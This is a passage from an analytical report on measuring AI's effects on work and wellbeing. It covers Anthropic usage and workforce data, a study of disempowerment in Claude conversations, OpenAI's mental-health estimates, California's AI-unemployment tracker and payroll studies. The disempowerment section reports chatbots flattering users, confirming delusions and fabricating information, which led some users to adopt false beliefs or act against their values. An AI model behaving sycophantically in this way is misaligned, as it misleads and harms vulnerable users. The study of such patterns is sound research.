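One person can add many agent-hours to the total by starting a single session that runs 12 subagents for 20 hours. An hour an agent spends on a failed approach counts as much as an hour it spends fixing a serious fault. The ratio measures how much AI is running, and doesn't show that AI does six-sevenths of the company's work or makes six-sevenths of its decisions. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents were still waiting for human input for 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions.

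The study also contains something closer to an outcome indicator. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, juniors fell from 27% to 9% of new technical hires, and from 21% to 14% of all technical staff. But these are shares of a growing workforce. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes the study as saying that the company had tripled in size in a year, while the technical share of its staff fell from 61% to 56%. If it grew from 1,000 people to 3,000, technical staff would rise from 610 to 1,680, and juniors among them from about 128 to about 235. The periods don't match exactly, but the number of junior technical staff probably went up. The number of new junior hires would have fallen unless technical hiring had at least tripled. Technical hiring was still growing, according to the study, so it is unclear whether the company hired fewer young people.

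Even so, AI probably contributed to the falling share of juniors. In non-technical departments, that share hardly changed. In an April survey, around a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI, a reason that payroll records wouldn't show.

A sentinel site can show how a change happens before it is common enough to count elsewhere. Anthropic's records show, for example, that employees with more agent output than they can read build dashboards and assign other agents to review it. The share of their Claude sessions devoted to such management rose from 10% to 22%. There was an earlier warning in August 2025, when some of the 132 engineers and researchers Anthropic surveyed were already worried about losing deeper technical competence.

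Data from one site can't provide an estimate for other organizations. Health agencies recruit a network of sentinel doctors so that one unusual practice won't distort the trend, but here the only site is Anthropic, which makes the AI its staff use. Those staff chose to work for an AI company, and many of them write software, the task people use Claude for most. A fast-growing company with plenty of money can also fill its vacancies with experienced people from other firms. If those firms then promote or hire juniors to replace them, the juniors missing from Anthropic's figures may be working elsewhere. A hospital or a building firm would differ in nearly all these respects.

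Some of the pattern appears at other companies. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports few layoffs but reduced hiring, based on interviews with people at 58 businesses that use Claude. That agrees with the American payroll data, in which the gap for young workers comes mostly from hiring. Interviews with Anthropic's customers can't show how common the pattern is, though, and firms that tried AI and gave it up would not be in the sample.

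### Why the surveys disagree

Official and independent surveys reach people who have never used Claude, but they give very different figures for how widespread AI use is. Appel and colleagues cite a Census Bureau survey in which 9.7% of American firms were using AI in August 2025, and a Gallup poll from the same year in which 40% of employees said they used it at work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) cites a third survey, which found that 46% used language models at work that summer.

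All three could be right. The Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" during the previous two weeks. An office manager who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email may not think of that as producing anything, and the owner who fills in the form may not know about it. The survey also gives every firm equal weight. If nine firms have ten employees each, a tenth has 910, and only the large firm uses AI, then 10% of firms use it, but as many as 91% of workers might.

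Both figures have since risen. *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, a *Fortune* article from December 2026, puts the Census figure at a quarter of businesses overall and more than 60% in computing and publishing. Comparing this with the 2025 figure measures growth only if the survey question stayed the same. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. Someone who has tried a chatbot twice since January is in the first group and contributes almost nothing to Anthropic's index, while a programmer who uses Claude all day may contribute hundreds of conversations.

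Daily use is probably a better indicator of exposure than occasional use. For an occupation that relies heavily on Claude, the index of conversations may be better than either. But only the surveys can show how many people don't use AI at all.

### What a rise in delegation would mean

Tracking delegation could help catch harm early. Employers presumably learn that a system can do a task before they hire fewer people to do it, so a change in use should come before a change in employment. Some evidence also suggests that the distinction between automation and augmentation matters. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the fall in young workers' employment was concentrated in occupations where AI automates work instead of augmenting it.

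That pattern was identified only in retrospect. Anthropic's first data date from December 2024, two years after the employment comparison begins. No one has yet shown that a rise in delegation in an occupation predicts a later fall in its hiring.

Appel and colleagues give two readings of the jump from 27% to 39%, which the percentages alone can't distinguish. Better models may have become able to do more tasks, which would put the people who do those tasks for a living at greater risk. Or users may have learned to get more out of the tool, in which case workers who adapted well could expect more demand for their skills and higher pay.

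The jump could also have had little effect on jobs in either direction, at least so far. In July 2026 Fortune (2026) reported on an essay by Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, who saw no significant impact of AI on the American labour market. According to a Chinese account of the essay, 新智元's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026), quality-adjusted AI output had grown by more than 2,000% in each of the two previous years, while unemployment in June stood at 4.2%, roughly full employment. McCrory expected this assessment to hold for 12 months and named two signs that would change it, neither of which measures how much people delegate. One was unemployment in exposed occupations diverging from unemployment in other occupations, and the other was a fall in the value of human expertise when people work with agents.

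The evidence on skills is just as ambiguous. For the June edition, Anthropic linked the survey answers of about 9,700 users to records of how they used Claude. Those who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay and job prospects, and were as likely as anyone else to say they were learning more. Anthropic accepts that these self-assessments don't rule out skill erosion. The survey also excluded anyone with fewer than five recent sessions, so it would have missed most people who had stopped using Claude because it was making them worse at their jobs. Only a test taken without AI could show whether heavy delegators had lost skills.

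Usage data could still help with the denominator problem in incident reporting, but calculating a rate of harm per conversation requires the total number of conversations, and the index publishes only shares of a sample. Anthropic has that total and could make the index much more useful to safety researchers by publishing it.

### The company holds the records

Anthropic decides which conversations to sample, which model labels them and when to publish. It released data by task with the September 2025 report, so outsiders can recalculate the shares, but they can't read the conversations to check the labels. It published only charts and totals for the study of its own workforce.

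Anthropic also has a stake in the results. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) notes that the company benefits from portraying its technology as revolutionary, because that attracts users and investors. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays a *Guardian* article in which outside researchers questioned the motives behind the workforce study, which appeared shortly before an expected stock market listing. Being able to say that its agents outwork its staff six to one helps a company appeal to investors.

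The same company would also have reason to play down job losses if it feared regulation, so its interests don't predict which way a given figure will be biased. Its publications are also mixed. McCrory found no significant effect on the labour market a month after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology. The company also acknowledges in its workforce study that none of its measures to protect staff addresses the slowdown in junior hiring.

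Deliberate distortion may be less of a danger than changes that outsiders cannot check. Companies redesign their products for commercial reasons, and each redesign can break a data series that researchers rely on, as happened in June 2026. One remedy, which Anthropic used in 2025, is to run new conversations through the old classifier as well as the new one and report both results. This avoids publishing the conversations, which would violate users' privacy. If Anthropic did this at every change, and let an outside statistician specify the test and receive only the percentages, other people could tell whether users' behaviour or the method of measuring it had changed.

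## Rates of harmful patterns in chatbot conversations

An index of delegation counts a user who has Claude translate a brochure the same as one who has it write a break-up message, though only the second is likely to regret it. To find conversations that users may regret, researchers have to classify them by their possible effect on the user. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) classified about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations this way in *Who's in Charge?*, looking for *disempowerment*, a loss of people's ability to judge, decide or influence outcomes for themselves.

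### Situational disempowerment

The study covers a narrow form of disempowerment that can occur within a single conversation, and leaves aside whether humanity as a whole is losing influence over its institutions. A person is *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their real values, or their actions go against those values.

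Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince this person that the land is degraded scrub when it is home to endangered species. It might press them into putting economic needs above the environment, against their own values. Or the person might know the facts and care about the forest, but submit an AI-written public comment that doesn't express their view because they are short of time.

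The researchers count a lost skill as disempowerment only if people need it to see the world accurately or to act on their values. Someone who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars but owns a GPS receiver would not count as disempowered. This gives the researchers a workable case definition, but it means their rates can't be used to measure deskilling.

A transcript seldom shows what a user truly values or what they did next. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measure disempowerment *potential*, meaning that a conversation is of a kind that could disempower someone. By this standard a doctor's appointment has potential too, because patients depend on the doctor for prescriptions and for their understanding of the illness, even if the doctor never misuses that position. Anthropic published these approximate rates:

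| Type of potential | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms delusions or fabricates information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

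Action distortion is the most common type at the moderate level and the least common at the severe level, so which type is most widespread depends on the severity threshold used.

The researchers also rated four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely: deference to the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability. About one in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Disempowerment potential was generally more common where these conditions were more severe.

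### How the classifier produced the rates

The sample was 1,499,397 conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations that had little bearing on the subject, such as purely technical help, and those where the user had malicious intent. That left 110,233, or about 7%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these from "none" to "severe" on all seven scales.

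To check the ratings, a person rated 50 conversations on the same scales, which gave 350 ratings to compare. Opus matched the person exactly on 74% of them and came within one level on 96%. In a separate test of the first stage, Haiku discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

These checks are too small to establish how accurate the severe rates are. At 0.076% of the sample, the number of conversations with severe reality distortion potential is

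1,499,397 × 0.00076 ≈ 1,140

If Opus wrongly rated just 1% of the 110,233 conversations it read as severe, it would produce about 1,100 false alarms, almost as many as the total number of severe cases reported. A sample of 50 conversations is too small to distinguish a 1% error rate from zero. Rating a moderate case one level too high would also count it as severe, and moderate cases of reality distortion are about five times as common as severe ones. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as precise estimates.

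Rates vary widely by topic. According to the paper, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some type, although Anthropic's own chart shows a figure nearer 9.5%. The rate was roughly 5% each for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development. Part of this difference comes from the definitions, under which ordinary help with code has no disempowerment potential.

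The overall rate therefore depends on what people use Claude.ai for. The move of coding work to Claude Code would raise the rate even if no conversation became worse, because it removes conversations that seldom raise concern.

For conversations with moderate or severe potential, Opus also checked for signs that the user had actually been disempowered. In 0.048% of all conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, they appeared to have acted against their values. Some had sent a message Claude drafted, then returned to complain that "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably lower bounds, since people who regret taking advice may never mention it in the same chat. But they had only a handful of known cases for testing this part of the classifier, so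 false alarms could also have inflated the figures.

### From conversations to people

Even a rare pattern can be common in absolute terms. Sharma and colleagues imagine a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day and apply their rate for severe reality distortion potential:

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000 conversations a day

The calculation assumes that the classifier is right, that one week in December was typical, and that a rate measured on Claude.ai holds for a chatbot with different users and a different model. Even if all three assumptions hold, the result counts conversations rather than people. It could represent 76,000 people with one such conversation each, or 7,600 people with ten.

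Over a longer period, the gap between these possibilities widens. Someone who has three conversations a day has 1,095 in a year. If every conversation carried the same independent risk, the probability of at least one severe case in that year would be

1 − (1 − 0.00076)^1,095 ≈ 0.57

More than half of such users would be affected. But if the same 1% of users had all the severe conversations, only they would be affected. The link with vulnerability and attachment suggests that the cases are concentrated, but the study examined each conversation in isolation, so it can't show how many came from the same person.

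### The rise during 2025

To study the trend over time, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, because Anthropic keeps these longer than ordinary Claude.ai conversations. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. A change of classifier partly explained the jump in Anthropic's delegation figures, but it can't explain this rise, because the same classifier was run on every month.

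Sharma and colleagues say they cannot attribute the rise to any single cause. A change in the models is one candidate, since the rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But the increase was gradual, over several months. Anthropic also reports that sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, has declined from one generation of models to the next. Sycophantic agreement was the most common way Claude's replies risked distorting users' beliefs.

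The rate may instead have risen because more vulnerable people started using Claude or rating its answers, or because existing users became more willing to tell it about their problems. Personal topics became more common in the sample, but the rate also rose within the highest-risk topics, so the change in the mix of topics can't fully explain the increase.

A change in feedback habits could raise the rate even if neither Claude nor its users had changed in any way that affects disempowerment. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 50 (5%) have disempowerment potential and 400 are complaints about failed tasks. If a better model fails less often and complaints fall to 100, users rate only 700 conversations, and the 50 with disempowerment potential make up 7.1% of them.

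One way to isolate the effect of the model is to ask every model the same questions. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on a fixed set of 3,000 simulated queries. The queries test, for example, whether a model corrects misinformation, or makes a major life decision for a user who asks it to. Because the simulated users stay the same, a fall in scores between two versions of Claude would suggest that the model's behavior had changed. If scores held steady, the model could still have changed in how it behaves over longer conversations, because the benchmark only measures responses to single queries. Many of the worst patterns that Sharma and colleagues describe developed over dozens or even hundreds of exchanges.

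### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI counts users as well as messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A further estimate is that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's users at more than 800 million a week in late 2025. At exactly 800 million, the estimates come to

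800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people in each of the other two groups

The groups overlap, so the three numbers can't be added together. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* refers to "millions of people" whose messages suggest emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. Those two groups together contain between 1.2 and 2.4 million people, depending on how much they overlap. The rates also depend on whether messages or users are counted. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages, a seventh of the rate for users.

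These estimates are even more sensitive to false alarms than Anthropic's. OpenAI explains that when a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Anthropic's three types of potential are about what a conversation might do to the user, whereas OpenAI's figures are about the condition the user appears to be in. OpenAI's figures therefore count a user who mentions a suicide plan the same way whether the chatbot persuades them to call a helpline or encourages the plan. OpenAI separately reported that an update had cut inadequate responses, judged against its own standards, by 65% to 80%. Clinicians who rated responses in such conversations agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

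OpenAI warned that later measurements might not be comparable with these. *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new rates. Applying the old rate of 0.07% to the new total gives 630,000 people, but the increase from 560,000 comes only from ChatGPT's growth.

An OpenAI report on teenagers followed in October 2026. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), fewer than 2% of teenagers use ChatGPT for more than three hours without a break. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026) adds that teenagers paused or stopped within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations that included a reminder to take a break. These are adoption indicators. The average of under 15 minutes a day is reassuring about typical use, but the teenagers most at risk may be among the few who talk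 to ChatGPT for hours.

### The clinical baseline

Some of those 560,000 people would have shown signs of psychosis or mania that week if ChatGPT had never existed. To estimate an excess, researchers would need to know how often the same signs appear in people of similar age, background and medical history who don't use chatbots. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the answer was 0.05% a week:

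800,000,000 × 0.0005 = 400,000 expected

560,000 − 400,000 = 160,000 excess

With a baseline of 0.10%, the expected number would be 800,000, and there would be a shortfall of 240,000.

Neither result would show how ChatGPT had affected users' mental health. A psychiatric survey diagnoses people through interviews, while OpenAI's system looks for signs in what they type. Many people with symptoms may never mention them to a chatbot, so a shortfall could mean that the system had missed those people. An excess could arise because people who are already unwell are more likely to seek out a chatbot. To show that ChatGPT made anyone worse, researchers would need to follow people from before they began using it and compare new episodes among users with those among similar non-users. An experiment that assigned use at random would address the selection problem more directly.

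Emotional reliance on ChatGPT is even harder to assess, because it has no baseline from before ChatGPT's release. Researchers would have to compare something that already existed, such as loneliness or time spent with friends, before and after the release.

Hospitals can provide the diagnoses that chat logs lack. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study at one large medical centre where 61% of “AI psychosis” cases involved people in their first episode of psychosis. People in a first episode may be especially vulnerable to a chatbot that agrees with their delusions. But the figure would be no higher than expected if 61% of all the centre's psychosis patients who used chatbots were also in their first episode.

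### Beyond a usage index

A rate per conversation is a more direct indicator of harm than a usage index because it depends on what happened in the conversation. It also avoids the denominator problem in incident databases, since the cases and the total come from the same sample. It can also reveal problems that users wouldn't report. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were below average where users appeared to regret their actions, but people who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations favourably, so complaints would be a poor way to detect reality distortion.

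The rate still doesn't show what happened to people afterwards, and there is no comparison group. Someone who asks Claude whether their partner is manipulative might otherwise have asked a friend, who might have agreed just as readily. Sharma and colleagues mention two randomised trials of sustained AI use, by teams led by Kirk and Luettgau, that found no discernible long-term benefit to psychosocial health or well-being, though a lack of benefit isn't evidence of harm. They also cite a study by Cheng and others that is closer to what a leading indicator needs, because it connects a pattern in conversations with a change in people. Participants who talked to a sycophantic AI about a real conflict were less willing to try to repair the relationship.

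Anthropic published the classifier's instructions, so other companies could apply them to their own chatbots. But here too, as with the usage index, outsiders can't check the ratings against the conversations. They can test the products, however. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent received an alert. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI replied that alerts can take several hours to become active after accounts are linked, so most of the tests may have ended too early. Common Sense Media, the non-profit behind the tests, answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough. Tests like these can expose a faulty safeguard, but only OpenAI's records could show how many teenagers in real danger had relied on it.

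## Trackers of AI and employment in California and beyond

Unemployment claims have two advantages over chatbot records. A public agency holds them, and they go back far enough for researchers to compare recent claims with those filed before ChatGPT existed. In May 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the Employment Development Department, which runs California's unemployment insurance, by executive order to publish a dashboard of AI's effects on employment based on its claims data. The California AI-Unemployment Tracker went online on 25 June and uses claims going back to 2017. *California becomes the first state to launch a tool* (2026), from Newsom's office, describes the tracker as an early warning system that will help the state decide where to offer job-search support and retraining.

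The California Policy Lab, a research institute at the University of California, developed the tracker with the department. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*. People who file a claim choose their previous occupation from a list. The tracker gives each occupation a score for its exposure to AI and uses the scores to sort each month's claims into three groups. Occupations in the top quarter of scores, such as software developers and customer service representatives, count as highly exposed, and those in the bottom quarter, such as truck drivers and nursing assistants, as having low exposure.

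### Two ways to score an occupation

The tracker's measure of *potential exposure* comes from a 2024 paper in *Science* by Eloundou and others. They asked whether a large language model could at least halve the time a task takes. A task scores 1 if the model could do so alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 if it could not. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by each task's importance.

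In their *Technical Appendix Tracking AI-Related Job Loss* (2026), Hyman and colleagues illustrate the method with invented scores for two occupations. Online merchants record sales and execute them, both tasks score 1, and so does the occupation. Gambling cage operators, who exchange cash for chips in casinos, score 1 for recording sales, 0.5 for executing them and 0 for logging phone calls. The three tasks are equally important:

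(1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.5

The cut-off for high exposure is 0.49, so a real occupation with this score would only just qualify.

*Observed exposure* uses the Anthropic Economic Index, specifically Claude conversations from December 2024 and January 2025. Each task's share of conversations is divided equally among the occupations that include it. Suppose 60% of conversations involve recording sales, 30% executing sales and 10% logging phone calls. The merchants and the cage operators share the first two tasks, but only the cage operators log calls:

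Online merchants: 30% + 15% = 45%

Cage operators: 30% + 15% + 10% = 55%

The cage operators now have the higher score, although the calculation doesn't show that anyone in a casino has used Claude. The sharing rarely matters, because 98.6% of tasks belong to a single occupation. A larger problem is that the formula doesn't adjust for how many people work in an occupation, so a large one can score highly because many of its workers use Claude occasionally. The scores also reflect who Anthropic's customers are. Computer programmers score 95% for potential exposure and 6.16% for observed exposure, while data entry keyers score 89.3% and 0.02%. Data entry keyers may use less AI, or they may use another company's product.

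Both measures are less precise for claims, because the claims system uses broader occupational groups. One group combines bookkeepers, who score 0.802 for potential exposure, with stock clerks, who score 0.182, and sports umpires. Its average is 0.533, so a stock clerk who chose that group on the form would count as highly exposed. Mistakes like this make the exposed and less exposed categories more alike, which could hide a real difference between them.

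### Comparing exposed with less exposed workers

A recession would raise claims in exposed occupations even if nobody used AI. Hyman and colleagues therefore use *difference-in-differences*, comparing those claims with claims from less exposed occupations over the same period. They set each group's claims at 100 in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and measure the gap that opens afterwards.

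Suppose claims by highly exposed workers rise from 10,000 a month to 13,000, while claims by workers with low exposure rise from 20,000 to 22,000. The indices are now 130 and 110:

130 − 110 = 20 points

If the exposed group's claims had grown only as fast as those of less exposed workers, there would have been 11,000 a month. The excess is therefore 2,000 claims a month. The baseline comes from the less exposed workers' claims rather than from an average of earlier years.

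This baseline is right only if the two groups' claims would have moved together without AI. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the claims moved together beforehand. Among California's graduates, claims from high- and low-exposure jobs were already moving differently before ChatGPT, which Hyman and colleagues say makes a causal interpretation harder. They found no such problem when they compared exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area with exposed workers in the rest of the state, a comparison they consider some of their strongest evidence.

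The comparison has no margin of error, because each group contributes just one total per month. It also uses total claims, not claims per worker. If the number of graduates in exposed jobs grew by a fifth, their claims would tend to grow by a fifth too, even if each graduate's risk of losing a job stayed the same. Incident databases also lack a denominator, but the problem should be easier to solve here, since official surveys estimate how many people work in each occupation.

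### The first findings

Across California, claims from the three exposure groups moved roughly in parallel from 2019 to May 2026, excluding the pandemic months. Highly exposed occupations accounted for 27.8% of claims in 2017–2019 and 30.3% in 2023–2025. Hyman and colleagues found no statistically significant increase in that share and concluded that there was no statewide surge in AI-related layoffs.

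The picture was different for highly educated workers. Claims from one group of graduates in highly exposed jobs rose from about 13,000 a month in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still at about 16,000 in May 2026. The California Policy Lab's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tool Linking AI Exposure to Unemployment Insurance Trends* (2026), the press release for the tracker, attributes these numbers to people with master's degrees and doctorates. The report itself attributes them to people with bachelor's degrees, and the other data support the report. In 2023–2025, bachelor's graduates filed 32.3% of new claims from highly exposed occupations, and people with higher degrees filed 13.7%. Highly exposed workers as a whole filed about 52,300 claims a month in June 2026:

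Bachelor's degrees: 52,300 × 0.323 ≈ 16,900

Master's degrees and doctorates: 52,300 × 0.137 ≈ 7,200

Only the figure for people with bachelor's degrees is close to 16,000. Claims from people with higher degrees also rose and stayed elevated, but they started from a much lower level.

The jump to 22,000 probably exaggerates the change. Claims in California vary with the seasons, and those from highly exposed occupations also rose in mid-2022, before ChatGPT was released. Comparing November with July therefore mixes any lasting increase with a seasonal one. The later figures are better evidence of a lasting increase because they stayed above pre-pandemic levels well into 2025 and 2026.

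In the Bay Area, claims from highly exposed workers rose by more than 50% after ChatGPT's release and, relative to their starting point, remained higher than in the rest of the state. They also rose in Information and Professional Services, two industries with many technology jobs. Claims in Information had returned to their earlier level by late 2025, but those in Professional Services had not. Hyman and colleagues found no large differences by age, sex or ethnicity. Claims by Asian workers in exposed jobs rose by more than 25% by July 2023 and stayed elevated, but those by Asian workers in less exposed jobs were elevated too.

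The monthly updates since then have been uneventful. The California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) gives these three-month averages for claims from highly exposed occupations:

| Data for 2026 | Potential exposure | Observed exposure |
|---|---|---|
| July | up 1.0% to 52,800 | up 3.1% to 72,500 |
| August | down 1.2% to 52,200 | down 1.0% to 71,800 |
| September | down 4.4% to 49,900 | down 9.1% to 65,300 |
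| October (seasonally adjusted) | down 1.3% to 49,800 | down 2.0% to 64,500 |

September's large falls in claims were seasonal. After seasonal adjustment, claims from exposed occupations had risen slightly. The October levels can't be compared with the earlier ones because only the October levels are seasonally adjusted. The Lab judged every monthly change to be within the range of recent fluctuations.

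### How large a layoff the tracker could detect

To check that layoffs caused by AI would appear in the data, Hyman and colleagues looked at six big companies that had publicly attributed mass layoffs to AI. The layoffs took place between March 2024 and April 2025. Unemployment claims from these companies were around 100 a week beforehand. They jumped in the week of the layoffs and stayed high for several weeks, with a disproportionate share coming from workers highly exposed to AI. After allowing for normal turnover, the researchers estimate that about 58% of the affected employees filed a claim within ten weeks.

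This is a useful test of whether exposed workers claim benefits when they lose their jobs. Some people had doubted it, since highly educated workers may find new jobs quickly and the benefit is at most $450 a week. But the researchers already knew where and when to look. Someone watching the statewide total would have had a much harder task. At a filing rate of 58%, the number of extra layoffs needed to move the three-month average by 700 claims, the size of October's fall, is

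(700 × 3) / 0.58 ≈ 3,600

If a company dismissed 1,000 exposed workers, the statewide figure would barely change. The breakdowns by region and industry are more sensitive because each includes fewer other claims, so the same layoffs would cause a larger percentage increase.

The test also relied on employers' own explanations for the layoffs. A company may blame AI when the real cause is lost customers, or may avoid mentioning AI for fear of criticism. Companies could become more reluctant to mention AI. In *California Executive Order Focuses on Worker Protections for Disruption Caused by AI*, Rosenquist, MacDonald and colleagues advise employers to word their statements about restructuring carefully, because linking it to AI might create legal obligations in future.

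### Other explanations for the rise

Technology companies hired rapidly during the pandemic, when people worked and shopped from home, and cut back afterwards. Many of their employees are graduates in exposed occupations, and many live in the Bay Area, so a technology slump would raise claims in the same groups as AI would. Hyman and colleagues think the initial rise in 2023 probably reflects this adjustment. They also mention restrictive monetary policy and fluctuations in the wider economy.

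The timing supports their view of the 2023 peak. They cite estimates that business adoption of AI grew from under 10% in 2022 to over 50% by February 2026. If AI had caused most of the extra claims, claims should have increased as adoption grew and the models improved. Claims by bachelor's graduates in exposed jobs instead peaked eight months after ChatGPT's release and then fell by about a quarter. In the Bay Area, the average exposure of people filing claims began to rise several months before the release, so something else must have started that increase.

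The post-pandemic slump is a weaker explanation for claims that were still elevated in 2026, because companies had already had several years to shed the people they hired during the boom. Ben Hyman and colleagues take this persistence as a sign that AI's effects may be starting to show. However, growth in the number of graduates doing exposed jobs could also keep claims above their old level, and the tracker doesn't correct for it. Hyman, quoted in Route Fifty's *California has started to track AI-related job loss* (2026), advised treating the findings as "an early signal".

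### Jobs that nobody loses

Unemployment claims can measure only the loss of a job somebody had. If a company has 100 customer service staff, two resign each month, and it stops replacing them, it will have 76 staff after a year. The resignations will produce no claims, because California pays benefits to people who were laid off through no fault of their own, and these people chose to leave. The people the company would have hired can't file a claim for a job they never had.

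Anthropic's interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude suggest that much of the adjustment is happening through reduced hiring. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. About a third of the reductions came from leaving posts empty after resignations. Most came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they once would have needed. One firm introduced an AI agent to check documents against its approval rules and cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%.

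Even a payroll count might not show those reviewers. If a firm with 20 reviewers planned to hire 30 more but hires only two, its headcount still goes up. The loss is relative to a plan that nobody outside the company has. If many firms do this, statisticians may see slower growth in the occupation, but they will need a separate estimate of how fast it would have grown otherwise.

Cuts to outside contractors are also hard to detect in California's unemployment claims data. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the interviews, says that nine companies reduced outsourced work such as software development, customer service and legal services. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) says that contractors, especially those overseas, felt the effects first. Overseas contractors who lose American clients don't file for benefits in California, and the claims data don't cover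 self-employed Californians either.

The interviews show how employers reduce their workforce, though Anthropic chose the companies for their variety, not to represent American business. The interviews are also consistent with the falling share of juniors that Wilmers and colleagues found among Anthropic's own technical hires. California may soon have a broader source, because the same executive order requires the Employment Development Department to report twice a year until the end of 2027 on what businesses say about technology's role in their hiring. Those reports could cover some of the jobs missing from the claims, if employers answer frankly.

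### The Stanford payroll study and its critics

Payroll records can reveal reduced hiring as well as layoffs because they show how many people a company employs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* and its later updates, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these records to find an employment gap, now about 19%, between young workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI.

California's claims showed no comparable pattern by age, but this doesn't contradict the Stanford result. Young workers often haven't earned enough to qualify for benefits, and some don't know they can apply. The tracker's charts also leave out everyone aged 16 to 25 because there are too few claims for a steady series, though the numbers are in the downloadable data. If the main cause is that companies are hiring fewer young people, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues believe, claims wouldn't rise much anyway.

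Hyman and colleagues say their analysis shows that falling headcounts in exposed occupations reflect layoffs as well as slower hiring. The unemployment claims show that some exposed workers lost jobs, but measuring how much those losses contributed to the gap among young workers would require linking the claims to employers' payrolls.

The most obvious alternatives to AI as an explanation for the Stanford gap are higher interest rates and the end of the technology boom, which came at about the same time as chatbots. To try to rule these out, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared more and less exposed workers within the same firm. If a company cuts all its recruitment by a fifth because borrowing has become expensive, both groups shrink and no gap opens between them. They also found the pattern when they excluded technology companies. These checks make a general slump an unlikely explanation,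 but a company short of money might cut its junior programmers first and keep its junior receptionists, and in a within-firm comparison that difference would still look like an effect of AI exposure.

Meng and Chen found similar falls in young workers' employment around the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions, which gives this objection some support. Employers seem to have found junior office staff easy to do without in earlier downturns too. But the United States has not had a recession on that scale since ChatGPT appeared, so an equally large fall now needs some explanation, and AI remains a plausible one.

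A direct test would compare firms by how much they use AI. If early adopters cut junior hiring before similar late adopters did, interest rates would be a poor explanation, since both groups faced the same rates. Hyman and colleagues say they would need data on AI adoption at individual firms before attributing the Californian pattern to AI.

### Little effect in national totals

Researchers elsewhere have looked for effects of AI on whole workforces and found few. Hyman and colleagues cite work by Gimbel and others at Yale University's Budget Lab that found no significant trend in how exposed unemployed people's occupations were to AI. That work used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of American households. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) used Danish administrative records and found that firms adopting AI did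 not significantly change their employment patterns.

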